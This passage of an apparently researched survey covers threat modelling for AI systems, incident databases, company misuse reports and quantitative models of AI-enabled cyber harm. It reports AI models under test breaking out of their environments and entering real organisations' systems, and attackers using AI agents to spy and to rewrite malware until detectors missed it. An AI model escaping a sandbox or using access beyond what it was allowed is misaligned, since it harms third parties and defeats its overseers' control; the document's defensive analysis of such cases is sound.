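The result looks far better than the students' results with STRIDE, but the task was easier. The tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have found everything the experts found, along with 52 others. The study doesn't report how many less relevant threats the participants kept, and nobody did the task without the tool. The study shows that people without security training can select relevant threats from a list that contains them, but not that they would notice a threat missing from the list.

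Von der Assen and colleagues also tried the tool with a law firm that was considering a language model for drafting objection letters. The tool suggested six threats to the confidentiality of customers' information. The firm set aside those that applied only during model development and one it already knew about, then concentrated on two: sensitive data in the prompts and sensitive data in the output. The resulting advice included removing names before sending a prompt and having someone review each letter.

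The estimates of loss are harder to trust. For customers leaving after a leak, the firm expected between zero and five events in ten years, costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. From these ranges, the tool calculated a pessimistic total of about 2.67 million francs, which is more than the 2.5 million that five events would cost at the top of the range. The firm had given 90% confidence in each range, so a higher total was possible, but the pessimistic figure is supposed to exceed the losses in 80% of simulations. A firm using such a tool should check the output against simple arithmetic before acting on it.

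Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's case study of STRIDE-AI came closer to measuring protection because it compared attacks before and after defences were added. But no second team chose defences using another method, or none, so the study can't show how much the framework contributed.

### AI models as threat modellers

AI tools can now list threats much faster than the students could. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, which writes threat models using a language model, STRIDE, ATT&CK and current vulnerability reports. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 threats from the tool with a reference set of 243 threats that experts had written for 15 case studies.

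Grofsky reports that the tool's descriptions were significantly simpler to read than the experts' and, according to a statistical test, similar in meaning. The tool also matched 85.4% of its threats to techniques in ATT&CK.

None of these figures is the share of expert threats that the tool missed. Grofsky compared meanings by representing each text as a list of numbers and measuring how closely two lists point in the same direction, a measure called cosine similarity. Two descriptions can score well just because they cover the same subject. For example, "a supplier could change the bank details on an invoice" and "an employee could change the bank details on an invoice" would probably score as very similar, though the company would need different defences. A match with ATT&CK shows that attackers have used a technique somewhere, but the technique might be impossible on the system being modelled.

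The tool produced more than 30 threats for each one from the experts, partly because Grofsky ran it repeatedly, so some of its output is likely to resemble an expert's threat by chance. A company would want to know how many of the experts' threats appear in one typical run, and how many useless entries its staff would have to read to find them.

*ThreatGPT* (Zisad, 2025) presents a similar assistant for public safety systems such as traffic control. A user describes the parts of a system and picks a framework, and the assistant writes a threat model using more than 50 examples. It then reviews its own draft for omissions, which could catch an empty section or a missing component. This is a weaker check than comparison with an independent expert, because a language model that lacks information about a kind of attack will probably miss it in the review too.

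The problem of long, automatically generated threat lists predates language models. When Scandariato and colleagues began their study, Microsoft had a prototype that generated a very long list of threats for users to prune, but its replacement no longer did so. Language models can fit their suggestions to a written description of a system, which should make the lists more relevant, but someone still has to decide which threats are real and which to fix first. The student experiments measured the work of listing threats, which now takes little effort with AI. They provide much less evidence about how well people can judge a list written by someone else or by an AI model.

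### What practitioners report

Surveys and interviews can show whether organisations use threat modelling and what makes it difficult. In an older study of 51 well-known companies that Scandariato and colleagues cite, 35 reviewed their software designs for risks. Grofsky cites a 2023 survey in which only 10% of IT leaders felt confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications. Both figures can be true, because a company can review its most important product carefully and never look at the others.

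Bernsmed and Jaatun (2019) interviewed people at four Norwegian organisations that develop software in short cycles. According to Mbaka and Tuma's summary, practitioners considered STRIDE worthwhile despite the manual effort, but developers lacked the expertise, and the systematic procedure didn't fit well with the way they worked. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier case study that identified 21 challenges in five projects at one company.

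Tuma and colleagues also report from the Norwegian interviews that developers took part in threat analysis at three of the four organisations. At two, they were responsible for finding the threats but needed help from security managers or consultants to analyse assets and risks. An organisation that also wants attacker profiles will probably have to get them from someone other than its developers.

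Practitioners may also do better than students. Mbaka and Tuma mention a study in which 25 practitioners learned a method adapted from military planning and produced very accurate results. But accurate results can still be incomplete. Of the threats the students identified, 81% were correct, yet they missed 64% of those in the catalogue. The best-known measurements of missed threats come from people who had just learned the method they used, and experts may miss fewer.

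Organisations were less prepared for attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews predate ATLAS, OWASP's guidance for agents and the other frameworks made for AI, so they can't show whether having these frameworks has made companies any better at stopping attacks.

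In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems and how much these attacks worried them. Nothing they measured about an organisation predicted whether it had faced threats, but the number of defences it had depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. Organisations therefore seem to act on their beliefs about who might attack them even without a formal attacker profile, so those beliefs are worth examining.

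Such surveys record only the attacks that people noticed, and Kumar and colleagues found that organisations lacked tools to detect or prevent attacks.

In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues (2024) asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six attacks that researchers study most. Each attack could apply to some real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information that outsiders rarely have. This supports the complaint by Apruzzese and colleagues that research threat models don't match what real attackers do.

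The finding is less reassuring for a company that runs AI agents, because prompt injection doesn't require that kind of access. A survey of teams that run agents would also have to ask who can put text in front of the agent, what the agent can do in response, and whether anyone would notice if it followed the wrong person's instructions.

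## Records of failures and attacks involving AI systems

Public records of AI failures and attacks, unlike surveys, describe particular events, so a team can use them to check whether its threat model covers what has already happened. Some sort events by what went wrong and others by who attacked.

### Records sorted by cause

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems in use, and anyone can submit one. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. By mid-November the newest entries had IDs up to 1828, though the highest ID isn't necessarily the total.

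Four entries from that month show how varied the incidents were. In Toyooka, Japan, an autonomous bus swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Radiology researchers in New York reportedly put patients' data into AI tools without authorisation. Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 victims. AI agents run by a safety-testing company tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Only the scam clearly involved people who meant harm, and they used AI against their victims instead of attacking an AI system.

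Every entry has a few core fields, including a description, the date, the alleged deployer, the people harmed and the system involved. Editors can add codes from several classification schemes. In one that is for working out technical causes, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), the editor records what the system was for (such as recognising faces), which AI technology it used, and what probably made it fail, such as too little training data. Because incident reports are often short and vague, the editor can also give a confidence level and quote the supporting text. For the bus, the cause would stay blank until investigators found one.

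The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks described in documents rather than events that have happened. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and coded each one by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other).

With these codes, a fraudster who tricks the refund assistant and a foreign spy who does the same are both coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. An employee who sets the refund limit wrongly before launch is coded as human, unintentional and pre-deployment. The robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing any mess is harder to classify. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as one "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The robot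 was pursuing its goal, but its designers didn't expect the outcome, so two analysts could reasonably choose different codes.

The number of entries for a risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository doesn't show how common it is, because a risk mentioned in ten frameworks could appear ten times without ever having happened. MIT keeps a separate tracker for reported incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants, in a note, not to confuse the two. The AI Incident Database also offers MIT's codes for classifying real events.

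Even counts of real events depend heavily on what qualifies. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws on news articles and counts hazards as well as harm. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 entries, more than ten times the AIID's highest ID. One entry is a lawsuit by Icecat, a Dutch data company, over OpenAI's use of its product database. Changes in counts over time can also be misleading. The AIID added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026), who writes its round-ups, explains that some came from editors working through older reports, including a batch from Kosovo.

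### Records sorted by attacker

Many of the attackers in MITRE ATLAS's case studies are researchers giving demonstrations, but AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, publish threat reports that concentrate on people who mean harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, used Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It was especially interested in military drones and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. To reach some of its targets, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers, where it had prepared malware for their laptops and phones. Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with public reports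 linking the group to Midnight Blizzard. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

An analyst can fill in most of an attacker profile from this account, but learns less about the causes of the failure. For example, the case study describes what the group did with administrators' passwords at the hotel companies, but not how the group got them.

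Most of the report is about people using AI against others. Of its seven categories of harm, only distillation, a form of model extraction, is mainly an attack on the AI model itself. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities.

Companies can also analyse many attackers together. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score out of 100:

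- Up to 35 points for threat, which includes how clear the person's intent is, how skilled they are and how they avoid detection
- Up to 35 points for "vulnerability", meaning how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm
- Up to 30 points for actual or potential impact

People mostly used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A person's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of their score, so it accounts for about 8% (0.28²) of the variation in the rest. The rest of the score is largely Anthropic's own assessment, not a measurement of damage, and a skilled attacker may need less help from Claude, so the low correlation doesn't show that skill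 matters little to the damage an attacker does.

### What is missing when the records are joined

Krawczyk and colleagues consider how to build a threat intelligence database for AI systems. It would cover attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, such as the digital fingerprints of tampered models and datasets. They rate ATLAS and the AIID as the most mature and reliable sources, but combining them would still leave many gaps.

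Most AIID entries lack the optional codes, which can cover an attacker's intent, the type of failure and the stage of a system's life. The core fields are nearly always complete, but none is for an attacker. The closest is the alleged deployer, the organisation operating the AI system. In the Taipei scam, the deployer and the attacker are the same people. But if a fraudster used a prompt injection on the refund assistant, the deployer would be the retailer, the victim of the attack. A program that copied the deployer into an attacker field would then record the victim as the attacker.

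The word "goals" could cause a similar mistake. Krawczyk and colleagues describe GMF's goals in one place as what the AI system is for, and in another as what the adversary wanted to achieve. Their example, identity recognition, fits only the first meaning. An analyst who used the second could wrongly record identity recognition as the attacker's motive.

| Record | Cause of failure | Identity | Capability | Intent | Target |
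|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID core fields | Only if the description mentions it | The deployer, who may be the victim | None | None | People harmed and the system involved |
| AIID with GMF codes | Probable technical cause | As above | None | The system's purpose, not the attacker's | As above |
| MIT's codes | Human, AI or other | None | None | Intentional, unintentional or other | None |
| ATLAS case studies | Deliberate attacks | A named attacker, often a researcher | Techniques | Short-term aims | A named target |
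| Company threat reports | Deliberate misuse, with some detail on how attackers got in | A code name and sometimes a suspected sponsor | Tools, methods and how much AI helped | Often inferred from the targets | Kinds of organisation, usually unnamed |

None of these records has a standard field for the attacker's budget or the number of failed attempts. An analyst needs both to judge whether a weaker attacker could carry out the same attack.

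A third source, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), describes weaknesses, but Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website. One report describes a flaw that involves no attacker, in which a language model rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country named.

Researchers who have combined sources have had few real attacks to work with. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) compiles 93 threats to machine-learning systems, with 26 taken from ATLAS, 12 from the AIID and 55 from academic papers.

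### Three cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Guru and colleagues explain that the group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source hacking tools. The agent found a flaw in a public web server that let it send commands into the victim's internal network. It collected keys and passwords there and used them to go further. A person set the overall direction and ordered the final download. The operation used 30 ATT&CK techniques, and although dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, it received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because the AI agent linked the steps by itself, a behaviour for which ATT&CK has no entry.

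The second case had no human attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. An AI-generated explanation in the OECD monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

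The third was a break-in at Anthropic itself, which became public in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems under its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises both sides' accounts from the Washington Post. Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agents got in through flaws in business software made by other companies.

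Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said the researchers saw business contacts and some basic user account records, but no conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It also said they had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. Both statements about time can be true, but someone who heard only the first would think the attack was easier than it was.

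凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article on the Post's story, gives more detail on the dispute. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, as good security research requires. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he called the problem common and difficult.

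The two companies also describe what was at stake differently. Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list chat messages among the places where a developer's know-how can leak, so an intruder might learn something valuable without accessing the source code or the weights. Nobody has published enough about the messages to show whether they would have been useful to a competitor.

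| | GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude models under test, 2026 | Cathedral, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | A web server flaw and exposed keys; misuse of Claude | Misconfigured test environments | Flaws in suppliers' software connected to internal systems |
| Identity | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Claude models; no human attacker | Known: the company came forward |
| Capability | An AI agent with open-source tools and human direction; budget unknown | The models' own hacking skill | AI agents and professional staff; under 12 hours after days of failure; cost unknown |
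| Intent | Espionage | Probably to complete the test | To expose weaknesses; probably also to promote the company |
| Target | Governments and critical infrastructure in several countries | Three real organisations, apparently by mistake | Anthropic's internal systems |

The intent row is the least certain. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, so a well-publicised break-in could help its business. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was also reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic while he worked there. Neither proves a motive, and people familiar with the matter said Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems of leading AI developers. A one-word entry for intent would leave out most of this detail.

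Capability is almost as difficult to assess. Based on time alone, Cathedral's successful attempt would fit RAND's lowest tier, but the company had raised $160 million and employed specialists. Without knowing what it spent, we can't say whether a hobbyist with the same AI models could have done it.

Analysts could assign different MIT codes to the Claude incidents. One focused on the break-ins might choose "AI" and "intentional", since the models were apparently pursuing a goal, while one focused on the test environment would choose "human" and "unintentional". The choice affects the remedy, because the first analyst would probably want to change the models and the second to fix the test setup.

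Some break-ins at AI companies might not appear in an AI incident database. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, one of the schemes the AIID uses, requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system. Cathedral's intrusion may qualify because the intruders used AI agents, but it might not have if people had exploited the same flaws by hand and exposed the same information.

### Whether real attackers use gradients

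The recent cases described here are consistent with the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers seldom use gradient-based methods. GTG-1002 used a web server flaw and stolen keys. GTG-20006 used phishing and hijacked hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic also describes a criminal, suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters group, who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

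In April 2026, members of an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They reportedly located the model using details from another company's data breach and used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so they needed no mathematical techniques.

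However, this is weaker support than it looks, because most of these attackers wanted to get into a computer network or an account, and gradients don't help with that. An attack that requires fooling a detector would be a fairer test, and GTG-20006's work on its malware comes closest. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and rewrote the parts that gave it away until the products no longer recognised it. This is the same kind of problem as the spammer's, who changes words until an email gets past the filter, but the group solved it by trial and error instead of with gradients. A defender who dismissed the research because it uses gradients would have overlooked a threat that it describes quite well.

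Distillation is another attack that researchers studied before it became a commercial dispute. It too needs only the model's answers, which is consistent with the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers don't compute gradients. But it also shows that criminals and competitors sometimes use methods from research papers.

Foundjem and colleagues seem to disagree, since they list a gradient-based attack among the dominant techniques. But 59% of their threats (55 of 93) came from academic papers, and others came from ATLAS, which records many attacks carried out by researchers. Their list is therefore better evidence of which attacks people have demonstrated than of which ones criminals use.

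The argument also depends on cost, which AI agents are reducing. If an agent can build a substitute model and compute gradients on it for a few dollars, an attacker has less reason to avoid the method.

### What the records leave out

Records of attacks leave out those that nobody noticed. Anthropic found the three Claude incidents only when it reviewed transcripts of past tests. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not detected the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Without the review, the incidents might never have entered any database.

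Undetected attacks also change the apparent mix of attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that amateurs attack AI companies 100 times in a year and spies attack them 20 times. If the companies notice half of the amateurs' attacks and a tenth of the spies', the records will contain 50 attacks by amateurs and two by spies. Spies would account for 17% of the attacks but only 4% of the records. A company that set its security budget by these records would spend too little on defending against spies.

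Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Martin notes that the company gives no overall figures for the scale of misuse, so readers can't tell how often people misuse Claude or whether the dramatic cases are becoming more common. A developer's report also covers only that developer's models, so it omits what an attacker does after switching to a downloadable model.

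Guru and colleagues had a larger sample, but they included only banned accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, so it is unsurprising that every action they observed fit the catalogue, at least at the level of individual techniques. They also found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain part of the rise.

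The attacker's identity is often uncertain even when the attack is well documented. Anthropic says investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state or a large criminal group, because individuals with AI can now run operations that would recently have needed a skilled team. Account records can also mislead investigators. One of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the service's records would have pointed first to the key's owner.

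Companies sometimes leave the identity blank for this reason. When Epoch AI reported the attempts to exploit its website, it didn't name the AI models involved because it hadn't independently verified their identities. Other companies may prefer to give a confident answer, particularly when it makes an intrusion look harder to prevent. Outsiders usually can't see the evidence.

Even a known attacker can be hard to classify. Another suspected ShinyHunters criminal claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. The bounty programmes' records would presumably list that person as a security researcher.

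## Numerical risk models built on attacker, target and method

Incident records can't tell a company how much harm to expect next year, or how much of it AI would add. To estimate that, an analyst has to turn a threat model into a calculation. For one kind of attack, the basic form is:

Expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

If five gangs each try 20 times a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $50,000, the expected harm is 5 × 20 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $500,000 a year. When an attack has several steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given that the earlier steps worked. An attack whose three steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 50% has a 10% chance of success.

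*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this form to estimate what AI adds. For each attack path, the analyst calculates the harm with AI, subtracts the harm without it, and then adds up the differences:

Added harm = Σ [(N × P × h) with AI − (N × P × h) without AI]

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. If AI doubled the gangs' attempts and raised their chance of success from 10% to 15%, the harm would triple to $1.5 million, so AI would add $1 million.

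### Choosing the scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed application so far in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, describing each by its actor, target and "vector", or method. They considered adding intent and the target's defences, but decided that intent follows from the actor and method, and defences from the target. Inferring intent this way works for a ransomware gang, but less well for a state that disguises sabotage as ransomware.

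The actors are grouped into RAND's five tiers, from hobbyists (OC1) to the top operations of leading states (OC5). The targets come from official US and British lists of critical infrastructure. The methods come from a Google DeepMind list that cybersecurity experts helped to expand.

| Tier | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Smaller companies and regional banks | Phishing, then changing the details on a genuine invoice |
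| OC2 | Organisations with valuable data | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Smaller companies | Phishing that installs password-stealing software; sale of the passwords |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Smaller companies | Ransomware, through a flaw in a public web application |
| OC3 | Large companies | The same |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage of control systems, reached through the office network |
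| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | The same |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to spies | Malware that keeps changing its form, and data theft |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the victim's size, as do the two infrastructure scenarios. Murray and colleagues paired them to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger, better-defended targets.

They favoured common attacks and left out any where they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine can't show what share of all attacks AI makes worse. They also left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This excludes some of the most worrying cases, in which AI makes an attack possible for people who couldn't attempt it before. The method has trouble with such cases anyway, because the number of attackers without AI is zero, which leaves nothing to scale up.

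### One scenario in numbers

Murray and colleagues published their full workings for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people who steal a company's data, encrypt its files and demand money.

To estimate the number of groups, the researchers assume there are 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a web flaw. That gives 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29, or about ten groups. With less likely assumptions, the number could be as low as one or as high as 40.

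They estimated that each group makes 150 attempts a year based on the work it can handle, 350 based on past cases, and 400 based on the income needed to keep it motivated. They chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The estimate from past cases is shaky because it assumes three or four successes a year for each person in the group. Some of the data behind it count successes per affiliate, but elsewhere the paper treats an affiliate as a whole group. If those data describe groups, the estimate should be about 35 instead of 350.

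The attack steps are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK. The researchers kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Nine of these steps can fail, and their chances of success are 60%, 50%, 70%, 85%, 65%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 80%. Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of success of 6.4%.

About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000. The total is about $0.8 million, so the expected harm without AI is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

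### From benchmark scores to estimates

The next step is to estimate how AI would change each number. Murray and colleagues measure AI's ability with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 vulnerabilities from real software). For each factor, they ask experts what its value would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task and every easier one. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier trial of this method on a simpler scenario with three attack steps.

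The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round for this one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts.

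Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. For example, Cybench's cryptography puzzles stand in for skill at negotiating a ransom, and Murray and colleagues say the benchmark is not ideal for this.

They connect the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to every factor, and each attack step also depends on the step before it:

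P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ to sₙ stand for success at steps 1 to n, B is the benchmark score, and "|" means "given". Including B matters because an AI model that is good at one step is often good at others.

To include the experts' uncertainty in the total, a computer fits a probability distribution to each expert's range for each factor. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Each run uses one expert, so a pessimist's estimates are multiplied only with each other. Repeating this 100,000 times gives a spread of possible totals.

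The table compares the ransomware scenario with and without AI, using the most likely value for each factor. The AI columns use Claude's estimates. The researchers didn't ask for new estimates of four steps because these already had at least an 85% chance of success, so their values stay fixed.

| | Without AI | Best AI of 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
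| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Get into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Move to other computers | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypt files and disrupt the business | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
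| Harm per year | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

With the best AI of 2025, the harm is 2.4 times as high, although none of the individual estimates rises by more than a quarter. Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among its causes using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the table, the chance of success grows by a factor of 1.63 and the total harm by a factor of 2.36, so the chance of success accounts for ln 1.63 ÷ ln 2.36, or 57%, of the increase.

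For the best AI of 2025, 90% of the simulated totals fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. The most common total is about $103 million, at the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. It isn't comparable to the $102 million without AI, which comes from multiplying most likely values together.

The results also depend on whether experts or Claude made the estimates. In the one scenario that both assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates implied much larger increases in harm than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times larger. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates for comparison.

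### Results across the nine scenarios

The best AI of 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were much higher still for AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four main factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm fell. Claude's reasoning was that the AI tools of 2025 might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a curve with this average:

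Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

An estimate of 10 attackers with limits of 1 and 40 has an average of 13.5. If Claude kept the estimate at 10 but narrowed the limits to 5 and 15, the average would fall to 10, even though nobody had claimed that AI would deter any attackers. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders anyone.

Results from the paired scenarios were mixed. AI increased the number of groups attacking smaller companies with ransomware but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. In the infrastructure scenarios, AI drew more attackers to large sites, especially at the higher level of capability, but successful attacks increased more at small sites.

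These results are dated, because the "best AI" in the calculations solved only 55% of Cybench's tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench's. Since GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, the highest capability level is probably a closer match for the best models of late 2026. But the estimates assume that every attacker can use such a model without safeguards. An analyst could relax this assumption by multiplying the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

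### Google DeepMind and the cost of an attack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, look at what attacks require instead of the harm they do. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the time, money or skill needed for steps that used to take a lot of it, because those requirements have kept most people from attempting advanced attacks.

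Their framework, developed at Google DeepMind, has four stages:

1. Collect typical attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning phases that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources.
3. Design tests of whether AI can make those phases cheaper.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for the model.

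To check the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. They estimated the working days and direct costs for each phase, and the researchers converted the days into costs at a rate of $500,000 a year. Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

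These shares limit how much AI can save by helping with only a few phases. If AI made weaponisation and reconnaissance free, the average attack would still cost 45% as much as before, a reduction of about 2.2x. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the developer Magic set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability at a "10x" reduction in cost. To reach that, AI would have to remove 90% of the cost, which means helping with nearly every phase.

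Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. They concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, but Gemini 2.0 Flash is far behind the models of late 2026. The list of expensive attack phases should stay useful for longer than the test scores, although it is based on 13 famous attacks, which may not represent the cheap ones that most companies face.

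An analyst can use the framework without knowing how many attackers there are or how much damage they do, which are the hardest numbers to estimate in the model by Murray and colleagues. Without those numbers, the framework doesn't estimate expected loss. For example, if an attack's cost falls from $100,000 to $45,000, the resulting harm depends on how many people want to attack and have a budget between those figures.

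### Cox's objection

In 2008, several methods for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argued that such methods can direct money to the wrong places. This objection also applies to the newer models, where threat is attackers × attempts, vulnerability is the chance of success, and consequence is the harm per success.

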